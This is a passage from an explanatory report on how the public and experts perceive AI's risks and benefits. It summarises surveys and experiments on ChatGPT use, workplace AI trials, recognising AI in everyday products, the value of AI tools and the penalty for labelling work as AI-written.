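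Even the inverse link between risk and benefit could partly come from how the scenarios were chosen, as Brauner and colleagues note. If researchers pick statements that sound either useful or dangerous and leave out those that sound like neither, the useful statements on the list will look safer than the rest. This is unlikely to explain the link fully, because it also appears when participants are compared with each other. Those who saw more risk across their 15 scenarios also saw less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64.

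The link also appears, more weakly, outside Germany. In *Revisiting the interplay of risks, expected benefits, and ethical implications of AI*, Rahman, Babiker and colleagues (2026) asked 316 British adults and 323 Arab adults in the Gulf states about cleaning robots and smart cars with different degrees of automation. The correlation between perceived risk and expected benefit ranged from −0.23 to −0.56 in Britain and from −0.11 to −0.33 in the Gulf, where the weakest correlation was not statistically significant.

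Rahman and colleagues asked how concerned people were about the ethical implications, rather than asking about value, and risk had more weight than benefit. For a smart car that still needed human guidance, the standardised weights were 0.39 for risk and −0.31 for benefit in Britain, and 0.52 and −0.15 in the Gulf. The wording may explain some of this, because the risk question also asked people whether they were "concerned". Which of the two seems to matter more may depend on which one the final question resembles.

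*Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) compared ratings of the 71 scenarios by only 60 participants in China and 52 in Germany. The German average for AI knowing personal secrets was −100%, so everyone who rated it must have chosen the bottom of the scale. The differences the study found between the countries are therefore weak evidence.

### Experts and the public

People who work on AI see less risk and more benefit in it than the public does. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 119 academic AI experts on the 71 scenarios with those of the 1,100 Germans.

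| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Average perceived risk | +19.3 | +34.7 |
| Average perceived benefit | +15.3 | −5.2 |
| Average value | −4.0 | −19.7 |
| Weight of risk in value | −0.195 | −0.361 |
| Weight of benefit in value | 0.623 | 0.703 |

The public's weights differ from the earlier ones because they come from comparing people rather than scenarios, using each person's average over 15 scenarios. The experts gave risk about half as much weight as the public did. The two groups' weights for benefit differ by little enough that the difference could be chance.

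Experts judge AI more favourably than the public does because they see less risk and more benefit, not because they give risk less weight. Applying the public's weights to the experts' ratings of risk and benefit gives an average value of about zero, slightly higher than the −4.0 the experts actually gave.

The experts' ratings of risk and benefit were also less strongly correlated (−0.30, compared with −0.64 for the public). This could mean that experts rely less on an overall feeling, but it could also mean that they know of more applications that are both useful and dangerous.

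The experts rated self-driving cars as slightly safe (−11.1 for risk, against +36.1 from the public), but they saw more risk than the public in AI knowing everything about them (74.4 against 60.8) and in AI dividing society (58.3 against 46.7). The two groups ranked the scenarios similarly by value.

The expert sample is a weak point. The researchers wrote to about 450 people, many from their own networks, and asked them to pass the invitation on. Eleven of the 119 experts described their knowledge of AI as basic. About four in five were men, and the group's median age was 36.5, compared with 51 for the public. Younger Germans in the public sample saw less risk and more benefit, so age may explain some of the gap between experts and the public.

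A larger American comparison found the same pattern. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 5,410 adults and 1,013 experts who had written papers for AI conferences or spoken at them. Of the experts, 76% expected AI to benefit them personally and 15% expected it to harm them, compared with 24% and 43% of the public. A third of the public were unsure. When asked about the country, 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive impact over 20 years, compared with 17% of the public.

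These answers date from the second half of 2024. *When experts and the public see AI differently* (Rossi, 2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index still used them to compare experts and the public.

### Why experts are more positive

Brauner and colleagues suggest that familiarity may make experts less sensitive to risk, and some evidence from the public fits this. Germans who reported a better understanding of AI saw somewhat more benefit in the scenarios (a correlation of 0.27) and somewhat less risk (−0.18). In *LLMs for health*, people who had heard of AI chatbots but never used them rated the health benefits lower than users did. But people who expect little from a chatbot have little reason to try one, so low expectations could cause inexperience rather than result from it. Experiments that give people experience of AI are a better test.

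Familiarity with AI doesn't reduce every worry. In the American survey, 70% of experts and 66% of the public were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI. Experts were nearly twice as likely as the public to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers (62% against 33%). Among experts, 63% of men expected AI to have a positive impact on the country, compared with 36% of women. Both groups work on AI, so familiarity alone is a poor explanation of this gap.

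A survey of 3,513 British adults found that people's views of AI were nuanced and did not depend on technical knowledge. Roshni Modhvadia of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, worked on the survey and disagrees with AI researchers who think the public distrusts AI because it knows too little about it. Many researchers do assume this, according to a University College London survey described in Communications of the ACM's *What Do You Think About AI?* Modhvadia's survey did find large gaps in awareness of where AI is used. While 61% had heard of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, only 18% knew that AI could help decide who is eligible for welfare, and learning this could just as easily alert people to a harm as to a benefit.

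Self-selection is another possible explanation. People who think AI is dangerous or pointless are less likely to make a career of it, and enthusiasts may be more willing to answer a survey about it. Neither comparison can measure how much self-selection matters. Researchers would have to survey students before they chose their subject and again some years later, to see whether those who became experts were already more positive than the others.

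Experts also have different things at stake, since AI increases demand for their skills, while a cashier may have reason to expect only fewer jobs. The American figures fit this explanation fairly well. The share of experts who expected to benefit personally was 20 points higher than the share who expected a positive impact on the country, compared with a 7-point difference among the public. This comparison is rough because the two questions offered different answer options. On job losses, 25% of experts were highly concerned, compared with 56% of the public.

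An expert's employer also seems to matter. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies, though people who distrust companies may avoid working for them. But if what people stand to gain or lose from AI explains much of the gap between experts and the public, both groups could be right about their own prospects, and teaching the public more about AI would not bring their answers together.

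## What happens when people use AI or are managed by it

If people are wary of AI because they have not experienced its benefits, using it should make them more accepting. People who use AI tend to view it more favorably. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024 and asked how often they used an AI writing tool such as ChatGPT. On seven-point scales, use was associated with 0.86 points more support for developing AI and 0.65 points more agreement that its benefits outweigh its risks, after adjusting for gender, education, income, religion and trust in science.

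AI use was less strongly linked to worry. When Palm and colleagues asked about eight possible outcomes, including faked election recordings and robots caring for the elderly, use was associated with a concern score only 0.26 points lower. *LLMs for health* similarly linked chatbot use to greater perceived benefit, but linked greater perceived risk to other traits, such as having more education or left-wing politics. People who use AI may notice more of its benefits without thinking it much safer.

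Other surveys find that users and non-users see AI very differently. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), most non-users had a low opinion of both the abilities and the impact of generative AI (AI that produces content such as text and images), while users were overwhelmingly positive about both. But only 6.5% of participants were non-users. Economic Innovation Group's *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion* reports that American workers who don't use AI are 31 percentage points more likely to call it a threat to jobs than workers who do. It suggests that use may act as "exposure therapy", because users see what AI still cannot do.

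None of these surveys can show that use changes opinions. People who already like AI may be quicker to try it, or something else, such as being young or working in an office, may lead people both to use AI and to like it. (The results that Palm and colleagues published don't adjust for age.)

### Before and after ChatGPT in Denmark

A Danish survey shows that people who take up an AI tool can already be more positive about AI before they try it. In spring 2022, some months before ChatGPT's release, researchers asked 5,899 people whether the benefits of AI in healthcare outweigh the risks. They asked the same people again in 2024. Of those who went on to try ChatGPT, 62% had said in 2022 that the benefits were greater, compared with 35% of those who did not try it.

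The survey also found some changes in opinion that might be due to using AI. Among people who had been unsure in 2022, 29% of those who tried ChatGPT had decided by 2024 that the benefits were greater, compared with 14% of those who hadn't tried it. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, education and diabetes. The participants were about 65 on average, and about half had diabetes. Among people who already had an opinion in 2022, those who tried ChatGPT were less likely to become unsure, but there was no clear sign that it made them more positive or more negative.

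Trying ChatGPT may therefore help people make up their minds, but not necessarily in AI's favour. When the researchers repeated the analysis without weighting the sample to match the wider population, unsure people who had tried ChatGPT were also more likely than those who had not to decide that the risks were greater. Across the whole sample, the share who saw mainly benefits fell from 40% to 35%, and the share who saw mainly risks doubled to 6.7%. Views among ChatGPT users shifted the same way, but less.

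### Half an hour with ChatGPT

Researchers have to decide at random who uses AI to separate the effect of using it from the effect of already liking it. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, did this with 1,041 working-age British adults in July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's release. They encouraged 504 people to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. Everyone improved an email about a workplace dispute, judged how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answered questions about a complicated text. The survey took about 28 minutes, and the best tenth of each group earned a bonus, which gave people a reason to try hard.

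Haslberger and colleagues had predicted that the ChatGPT group would become more negative about AI. Instead, its members were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely than the others to say that people like them would benefit from AI and that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. They were also 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some of its uses.

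The answers about humanity are the most surprising, because editing an email tells people very little about whether AI could threaten it. The affect heuristic could explain the change, since the great majority of the group found ChatGPT useful, and a good experience with one tool may have improved their feeling about AI in general. They may also have reasoned that anything with ChatGPT's limitations was unlikely to be that dangerous.

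Haslberger and colleagues had also predicted that using ChatGPT would make people more afraid for their jobs, but on average it did not. Few people in either group thought they were likely to lose their job to software or a robot within five years. Participants also answered a question about losing their job because of poor technological skills or to someone with better ones. This fear rose among some people and fell among others, which the average does not show.

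| Share who thought this likely | Did the tasks without ChatGPT | Did the tasks with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 13% | 7% |
| Men | 8% | 10% |
| People with a university degree | 11% | 8% |
| People without a degree | 6% | 14% |

The increase among people without a degree was statistically significant, but comparing many subgroups will produce some differences by chance, so this result needs repeating in a larger sample. If the increase is real, the same half-hour reassured some people about AI in general while making others feel that better-qualified colleagues would get more out of it.

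### Support for people who lose out

The ChatGPT group was also more in favour of the government providing retraining. It may have been more supportive of unemployment benefits and guaranteed jobs too, but those results were borderline. Haslberger and colleagues think that using ChatGPT made people expect gains for themselves and disruption for others, so they wanted the state to help whoever lost out. If this is right, people can enjoy AI's benefits and still want protection from its effects.

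The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that attitudes improved. The researchers had predicted that support for social policy would increase, but because people would fear for their own jobs. They did not preregister the explanation that people were concerned for others, and they did not measure whether participants were thinking about other people. The increase in support for retraining came entirely from men, whose average rose by 0.3 on a five-point scale. On unemployment benefits, men's support rose by about 0.3 and women's fell by the same amount. The journal version, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2025), claims only that using AI strengthens support for "activating" policies, which help people train and find work.

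All the participants already had ChatGPT accounts at a time when most British people had never used ChatGPT, so they were probably more open to new technology than average. But only 30% used ChatGPT at least once a week, and 23% never used it. Leaving out the frequent users gave similar results.

A more serious limitation is that people answered the questions straight after the tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect lasted even a week. Because researchers had just encouraged them to use the tool, they may also have guessed that the researchers approved of it. The experiment also took place when chatbots were new and few workplaces had adopted them. *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025), the University of St.Gallen's summary of the research, acknowledges that people may fear more for their own jobs as companies use AI more widely.

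### A short conversation

A smaller experiment three months earlier found a narrower effect. Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues (2025), in *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, studied 220 people in April 2023, when many still had little or no experience with chatbots. Some had a short conversation with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and the rest did not.

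People who talked to the chatbot feared it less and enjoyed it more, although they also became more critical and realistic about its abilities. They were also less afraid of AI in medicine, but not in more abstract or speculative areas, and they were no more hopeful about what AI could do for society.

This result may still be compatible with the British finding that people who used ChatGPT were less likely to see AI as a threat to humanity, because 220 people are too few to detect a small effect. If half of them talked to the chatbot, chance could produce a difference of up to about 13 percentage points between the groups on a yes-or-no question. Every effect on attitudes that Haslberger and colleagues found was smaller. The experiences also differed, since the British participants had ChatGPT's help with paid work, while a chat may offer no practical benefit.

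### Working for an algorithm

In both experiments, people used a tool they controlled. But many people encounter AI through decisions somebody else's software makes about them, such as whether they get a loan or which shifts they work. In Quinnipiac University's March 2026 poll, 80% of Americans said they would be unwilling to take a job with an AI program as their direct supervisor, setting their tasks and schedule.

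A 2023 field experiment gave a mild version of this to American workers recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The researchers first asked the workers whether they supported using algorithms instead of officials to make decisions such as where police patrol, who gets parole and who receives food stamps. They then offered the workers more work, which would be either cataloguing short texts for $1 or rating comments for $3.

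Three days later, the workers learned which job they had been given. Some read that an algorithm had assessed their suitability, and others that a named member of staff had. The researchers had actually assigned both the job and the explanation at random, and everyone did the same task, whatever their job was called. Four to seven days later, the workers received another survey, apparently from a different employer, which repeated the questions about public policy, and 1,502 people completed it.

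Workers who thought an algorithm had chosen their job were less satisfied with it and put less effort into it. However, they were as likely as other workers to support using algorithms in public policy, whether or not the algorithm had given them the better-paid job.

In the algorithm group, 73% of workers later remembered correctly that an algorithm had assigned their work. One complained that "an algorithm doesn't know me personally". Workers made similar complaints about human managers, such as "Danielle has no idea who I am or what I can do", so some of the resentment was about being judged on very little evidence.

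This experiment is a weak test of whether experiencing AI's benefits makes people more accepting. The workers who earned $3 did benefit, but a human manager could have given them the same job, so they had no particular reason to credit AI. The policy questions also had little to do with their experience. Somebody can dislike having an algorithm as a boss without having a view on whether one should decide where to put street lights. The experiment does count against the idea that people come to accept AI in government just by getting used to dealing with it, although a single encounter may be too little for that.

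### Reading about AI

The same workers did change their minds after reading about AI. They each rated eight comments by experts as positive or negative. Some read comments about AI, and the rest read comments about fashion. For those who read about AI, the researchers chose at random whether seven of the eight comments were favourable or unfavourable.

Workers who read mostly favourable comments were more supportive of algorithms in public policy days later than those who read about fashion. The favourable comments raised support by 12 percentage points for using algorithms to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, and the unfavourable ones lowered it by 8. Neither had much effect on opinions about using algorithms in decisions on parole or restraining orders, where support was lowest to begin with.

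Both favourable and unfavourable comments swayed workers who had started out with the opposite view. Among those who read favourable comments, 26% named AI's accuracy as the most convincing point and 21% named safer workplaces. Among those who read unfavourable ones, about a quarter named racial discrimination.

Reading the comments may have had more effect than experience because they were about AI's consequences for society, while the job assignment was a private matter. People may not connect their own experience with AI to public policy unless someone points out the link. A woman whose chatbot saves her an hour a week, for example, might not think of that when a pollster asks how AI will affect the country.

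### Eight weeks with an office assistant

These experiments involved at most a few hours of contact with AI, so their results may reflect the appeal of something new. A longer study, *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (Shoghli, Banani Ardecani and Mohamadi Hezaveh, 2026), surveyed 124 employees of North Carolina's transport department before and after an eight-week trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Excel and other office programs. Before the trial, 81% had used it little or not at all.

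After eight weeks, the employees rated Copilot less useful than they had expected, with the average falling from 3.85 to about 3.6 out of 5. Before the trial, 88% expected to use it for summaries, and 92% reported doing so afterwards. But 74% had expected to use it for data and charts, and only 43% did. One employee wrote that "the functionality in Excel is lacking".

These employees had overestimated AI's benefits, whereas the explanation based on inexperience assumes that people underestimate them until they see them. Of the 19 most enthusiastic employees, 13 became less so, while 14 of the 35 sceptics became more positive. Some of this movement would have happened without Copilot, because people who give extreme answers in one survey tend to give more moderate ones in the next, but that cannot explain the fall in the whole group's average rating.

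The employees' worries changed too. The table combines figures that Shoghli and colleagues report separately for staff who became less favourable to Copilot and for everyone else.

| Concern about Copilot | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74% | 44% |
| Privacy and data | 56% | 22% |
| Jobs and skills | 17% | 44% |
| No concerns | 18% | 39% |

By the end of the eight-week trial, more people had no concerns, but the number worried about jobs and skills, including relying on AI too much, had more than doubled. In the British experiment, half an hour with ChatGPT had not made people more afraid for their jobs on average. Eight weeks is long enough for people to notice which parts of their jobs the software can do, and perhaps which skills they have stopped practising.

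The trial had no comparison group, so something other than Copilot could have caused these changes. News about AI and employment during the trial could have made people more worried about jobs. Employees also had privacy training and had to keep confidential information out of Copilot, and these precautions may have reassured them more than using it did.

Over a longer period, feelings about AI may fade. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for more than a year. They came to rate themselves as more dependent on AI, while their positive and negative attitudes toward it both weakened. People can rely on a technology every day without feeling strongly about it, as most office workers do with email.

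### More use, worse opinions

Americans are using AI more even as their opinion of it worsens. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026, and the share who had used it to analyse data rose from 17% to 27%. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 percentage points. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, although the question's wording had changed.

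Age groups show a similar mismatch between use and opinion. According to Gottfried and colleagues, 57% of adults under 50 use ChatGPT, compared with 28% of those aged 50 and over. But 48% of adults under 30 expect AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over.

These trends could occur even if using AI makes people more positive about it, as long as something else is making everybody more negative. As a rough calculation, suppose that using AI makes a person 8 percentage points more likely to see it as beneficial, the top of the range that Haslberger and colleagues found. If another 14% of the population starts to use it, the national share with a favourable view rises by only about one point (0.14 × 8), far too little to cancel an 11-point increase in pessimism.

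By the same calculation, the favourable share would rise by only 8 points even if the effect found in the experiments were permanent and everybody in a country went from never using AI to using it.

### Young people who use AI every day

Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) lets readers compare opinions among people who use AI to different degrees. It covers Americans aged 14 to 29, and Route Fifty's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026) reports a sample of 1,572 people, surveyed in February and March. Over a year in which their use of AI hardly changed, the share who said AI makes them angry rose from 22% to 31%, and the share who said it makes them excited fell from 36% to 22%.

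| AI makes me … | Daily users | People who never use AI |
|---|---|---|
| curious | 69% | 28% |
| excited | 44% | 4% |
| hopeful | 38% | 2% |
| anxious | 28% | 60% |
| angry | 18% | 59% |

Daily users felt much better about AI than people who never used it, but they too had become less positive. Their excitement had fallen by 18 points in a year and their hope by 11.

Anger, however, stayed at about the same level among daily users, who make up 22% of this age group. The overall rise of 9 points must therefore have come mostly from the other 78%, among whom anger would have had to rise by roughly 12 points. Regular use may prevent anger, or angry people may avoid AI or give it up. Gallup's figures cannot show which, because they do not track how each person's use and feelings changed.

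### Why experience does not settle the matter

The experiments and the trend may differ because people enjoy AI at first and then tire of it. The fall in excitement among daily users fits this, as does the disappointment with Copilot in North Carolina. But people who lose interest in a product do not usually become angry about it, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

People may also resent AI when they feel they have no choice about it. In Gallup's survey, 52% of school students thought they would need to know how to use AI in further education, up from 47% a year earlier. The workers who put less effort into a job that an algorithm had chosen for them also fit this idea. However, only 28% of school students said their school gave them AI tools for schoolwork, so few of them can be using AI because a teacher told them to. None of these experiments compared people who chose to use AI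 with people who had to. An employer could test this by requiring some randomly chosen staff to use an AI assistant and leaving it optional for the rest.

People may also benefit from AI themselves and still worry about its effect on society. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 77% of respondents said they felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of chatbots and 70% said they felt worried about the risks, so at least 47% felt both. For these people, another good experience with a chatbot would confirm what they already believe about the benefits, but their worries are about something else.

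Fears about jobs fit this explanation less well. American workers put their chance of losing their job to AI within two years at about one in five on average, while those who use generative AI at work put it at one in four. If people who use AI gained from it and worried mainly about others, they should be less worried about their own jobs. Yet Economic Innovation Group found that workers who use AI are much less likely than other workers to call it a threat to jobs in general. Both differences could come from the kinds of job that AI users have, or from their seeing more clearly which tasks AI can and can't do.

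Knowing more about AI does not seem to calm people either. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 50% of Americans who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. Those who said they knew a great deal were also more likely to be very excited (12% against 3%). People rated their own knowledge, but the results lend some support to the view that the worry is well founded, or at least that ignorance does not cause it.

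None of this explains why opinions got worse when they did. Zach Hrynowski, a researcher at Gallup, suggested in Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026) that young people's anger may come from worsening prospects for entry-level workers. The survey offers some support for this suggestion. Among employed young people, the share who thought the risks of AI in the workforce outweighed the benefits rose from 37% to 48% in a year.

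Young people have also become less convinced of the benefits. The share who agreed that AI helps them finish work faster fell from 66% to 56%, and the share who said it helps them learn faster fell from 53% to 46%. Eight in ten thought that AI tools designed for speed were likely to make learning harder in future.

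## AI in everyday products, and what the label "AI" does

People who open a chatbot know that they are using AI, but people who follow a phone's driving directions or check tomorrow's weather may not, and they can benefit from AI for years without crediting it. If many people are in this position, pollsters who ask them about "AI" may learn only their opinion of chatbots, not of the AI they rely on most.

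### Recognising AI in everyday products

Almost two-thirds of Americans use AI without realising it, according to Gallup (2025). In late 2024 Gallup asked 3,975 adults from a probability panel whether they had used an AI-enabled product in the past week, and 36% said yes. It asked separately about six common kinds of product, and 99% had used at least one. The six were navigation apps, virtual assistants, weather apps, streaming services, shopping websites and social media (Axios, *Nearly all Americans use AI, though most dislike it, poll shows*, 2025). Jones (2025), in *Most people don’t know they’re using AI in their everyday apps*, reports that most people recognised that assistants such as Siri use AI, but fewer recognised it in weather apps, maps and streaming.

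Part of this gap comes from how Gallup defined AI: "computer systems able to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence", according to Tech Brew (2025). Someone who opened Netflix only to finish a series would count as an AI user, even though its recommendations did nothing for them that week. People can also reasonably regard a route planner as ordinary software. DEJAN's *Anti-AI sentiment attaches to visible AI*, a company's round-up of research, repeats the old observation that people stop calling a technique AI once it works well, as happened with chess programs and spam filters. If that is right, people will usually not credit AI for its most dependable benefits, because they will use the term only for newer, unproven techniques.

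Pew Research Center's *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* tested more directly whether people could recognize AI. In December 2022, 11,004 American adults answered six multiple-choice questions, each with four possible answers, only one of which used AI, and a "not sure" option. For example, the correct answer to the question on health products was a fitness tracker, and the other choices were a thermometer, a home COVID-19 test and a device that measures oxygen in the blood.

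| Use of AI | Share who identified it |
|---|---|
| Fitness trackers that analyse exercise and sleep | 68% |
| Customer service chatbots | 65% |
| Product recommendations based on past purchases | 64% |
| Security cameras that recognise faces | 62% |
| Music playlist recommendations | 57% |
| Email services that sort out spam | 51% |

Only 30% got all six right, and 31% got two or fewer. Some correct answers must have been lucky guesses. On the spam filter question, 51% of Americans answered correctly. If everyone who didn't know had picked one of the four answers at random, only about 35% would have known (35% plus a quarter of the other 65% is about 51%). Since people could answer "not sure" instead of guessing, the true figure is probably between 35% and 51%.

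Americans now notice AI more often. In February 2026, 36% told Gottfried and colleagues that they interacted with it at least several times a day, up from 27% in the 2022 survey. Much of the increase may come from chatbots, which are obviously AI. Another 34% thought they interacted with AI less than several times a week, which is hard to reconcile with how many people use maps, streaming and social media. AI also keeps appearing in familiar products, and 10% of adults weren't sure whether they had ever read an AI summary at the top of search results.

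People rarely think of everyday products when they hear "AI". In Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), 29% said chatbots came to mind first, 8% named robots or science fiction, and 3% named search engines. Pew's list of answers has no category for maps or spam filters. In 2017, five years before ChatGPT, 79% of Americans told Gallup that AI's effect had been positive. People may have liked AI more when the word made them think of navigation and streaming, though Gallup's question differed from those in recent polls.

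### Putting a price on a free service

Few people pay for a spam filter or an online map, so sales figures are a poor measure of what these services are worth to their users. Economists instead ask what is the least money people would accept to give up a service for a while, an amount called willingness to accept. If a woman would give up online maps for a month for $15 but not for $10, a month of online maps is worth between $10 and $15 to her.

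In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) used this method to value chatbots and similar tools. In March 2026 they asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up "all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, or Copilot" for a month, starting the next morning, in exchange for money. Each person got one offer, picked at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500.

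A single yes or no reveals little about one person, but together the answers show what share of users would refuse each amount. If 40% refused $20 and 30% refused $50, for instance, then about 10% of users must value the tools at between $20 and $50. By fitting a curve through all seven shares and adding up the values along it, Brynjolfsson and colleagues arrived at an average of $124.50 a month. They took the number of users from another survey, in which 56% of adults used generative AI, and applied that share to Americans aged 18 to 64. The total is then:

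$124.50 a month × 115.33 million users × 12 months = $172 billion a year

For comparison, the companies' worldwide revenue from consumers was about $14 billion in 2025, so users seem to get far more out of these tools than they pay for them.

The amounts people wanted varied widely. Half of users would have given up every AI tool for about $11.50 a month. If everybody valued the tools at that amount, the total would be $16 billion. But 12% refused even $500. The researchers capped their valuations at $500, so this group contributes $60 of the $124.50 average (0.12 × 500). If they had all wanted $1,000, the total would rise to about $255 billion. The headline figure therefore depends heavily on a small group of keen users and on a cap that the researchers had to choose.

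The offers were also hypothetical, and people may ask for more when they won't be paid. An earlier study of Facebook, described in slides from ESCoE (2025), a British research centre for economic statistics, gave participants a financial reason to answer honestly. The median Facebook user in 2016 and 2017 wanted about $38 to give it up for a month, more than three times the median for all AI tools in 2026, even before adjusting for inflation.

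Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not count AI's harms to other people, or effects such as addiction and lost expertise. A related weakness is that they measure how much one person would have to be paid to give up a tool that everybody else keeps. An office worker might demand $200 to go without a chatbot because her colleagues all use one, even if she wishes that nobody had it.

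That may help explain why Americans can value AI more while disliking it more. The average value per user rose by 27% between July 2025 and March 2026, while Quinnipiac's polls found growing pessimism about AI. The total value had reached $183 billion by July 2026, according to Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?*, but the value per user had fallen slightly since March and the growth came from new users.

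The estimate also leaves out most of the AI that people do not recognise. Respondents were thinking about ChatGPT and its competitors, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that respondents may have overlooked the generative AI inside search engines and customer service. Researchers could instead ask people how much they would need to be paid to go without their spam filter for a month. The answers would be valid even from people who did not know that the filter used AI. But they would measure the value of the whole filter, including some that is not due to AI, since simpler software could catch some of the same junk.

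### The same story with a different author

Labeling the AI in products people like might help them connect the two, but the largest set of experiments on such labels suggests that it could also lower their opinion of the products. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports 16 experiments on creative writing, run with 27,491 participants between March 2023 and June 2024. Everyone read a short piece, usually a poem or story that the researchers had produced with ChatGPT. The researchers told some readers, chosen at random, that an AI had written it and others that a person had. Readers then rated the piece. The earlier experiments used scales from 1 to 7 for quality, creativity and enjoyment.

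According to a magazine summary, *The authenticity penalty*, the AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 16 experiments. The difference was small, at 0.24 standard deviations. If you picked one reader from each group at random, the one who believed the author was human would give the higher rating about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference.

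Raj and colleagues tried many ways to remove the penalty, including giving the AI a name and a gender, but none worked reliably. Their *Online Appendix* describes an experiment that used five prize-winning stories by human writers, so readers could not have been reacting to ChatGPT's prose. They liked the stories less when they thought an AI had written them, and the penalty was almost the same when they thought a person had written them with AI's help.

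The most likely reason is that readers saw the work as less authentic. When the researchers controlled for authenticity ratings, the penalty almost disappeared. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the penalty, because readers rated authenticity after learning who the author was. Some may have liked a story less for another reason and then rated it as less authentic too.

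Labels have a less consistent effect on practical material than on creative work such as poetry, which readers may want to come from somebody who has felt something. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 people read AI-written arguments about public policy. The label changed their beliefs about who had written the arguments but had no significant effect on the arguments' persuasiveness.

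Labelling adverts as AI-made has mixed effects. In research that MediaCat's *AI disclosure* summarises, telling people that AI had made an advert reduced the share who clicked on it by 2.23 percentage points. The effect was larger for handmade products and smaller when the advert promoted the efficiency of machines. An industry study of 900 Americans, covered in TV Technology's *Study*, found that labels did not harm video adverts. The evidence closest to everyday products is a 2024 experiment that DEJAN describes, in which more than 1,000 American adults read product descriptions with or without the words "artificial intelligence". Those words made people less willing to buy in every product category. This suggests that authenticity is not the only problem, because people don't expect human feeling from a household appliance.

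### Whether a good spam filter makes other AI more acceptable

People who learn that AI runs their spam filter might come to see AI in general as more useful and, through the affect heuristic, as safer too. Pew's recognition test offers some support for this. Among people who got all six answers right, 31% were more concerned than excited about AI and 21% were more excited than concerned. The national figures were 38% and 15%, which implies about 41% and 12% among people who missed at least one answer.

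Knowledge may not be the cause, however. Among people with a postgraduate degree, 53% got all six answers right, compared with 14% of those who had gone no further than high school. Richer people also did much better than poorer ones. Educated and well-paid people may expect to gain more from AI regardless of how well they recognize it in everyday products.

Even if knowledge accounted for the whole difference, teaching every American to recognise all six uses would have reduced the concerned share only from 38% to 31%, still well above the excited share. Concern rose by 14 points the following year, twice the size of that reduction.

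A good objection to the lesson itself is that these technologies differ and carry different risks. A spam filter makes one narrow kind of decision, its user can check the junk folder, and a mistake usually means a missed email. A chatbot can give dangerous medical advice. A hiring program may sort applications in much the same way as a filter sorts email, but its mistakes keep people from getting jobs, and the people it rejects can't check its work. A spam filter that works well is not a reason to trust hiring software, so the public hasn't necessarily misunderstood AI if its good opinion of one use doesn't spread to others.

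People do seem to judge different uses of AI separately, as the Annenberg survey found. In Gallup's 2024 survey, Americans who had used five or six of the everyday products in the past week were more positive than lighter users about AI's effect on medical diagnosis and treatment, but more negative about its effect on the spread of false information. If using these products improved people's feelings about AI as a whole, both opinions should have been more positive. (Many of these people presumably didn't know that the products contained AI, so the comparison shows the effect of use better than the effect of awareness.)

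Raj and colleagues came closer to testing awareness by having participants in some of their experiments first read articles about AI's impressive intellectual or emotional abilities. The articles raised participants' opinion of what AI could do, but participants penalised AI-written stories as much as before. Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, notes that the participants came from an online platform whose members tend to be comfortable with technology, so other people might respond differently. Stories are also an unusually hard case, because readers who think AI is very capable can still want a human author.

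Telling people which products use AI could also draw their attention to uses they dislike, such as social media feeds. Researchers could test this directly by telling one randomly chosen group about the AI in their spam filter, a second about the AI in their social media feed and a third about neither, then asking all three groups about chatbots and hiring software.

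## Self-driving cars and the crashes that do not happen

People who learn that AI runs their spam filter can open the junk folder and see what it caught, but they can't see the crashes that self-driving cars avoid. Suppose human drivers would have had 100 injury crashes over some distance, and self-driving cars have 82% fewer. The 18 crashes that still happen have victims, police reports and perhaps television coverage, while nobody can identify the people spared by the other 82. A cyclist may get home unhurt because the car behind her that evening was self-driving and not driven by a drunk, but neither she nor anyone else can know that.

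The imbalance becomes more noticeable as a fleet grows. If the cars drive ten times as far at the same crash rate, they will prevent 820 crashes and have 180, but newspaper readers will see only that the number of crashes has risen tenfold.

### Waymo's figures and its human benchmark

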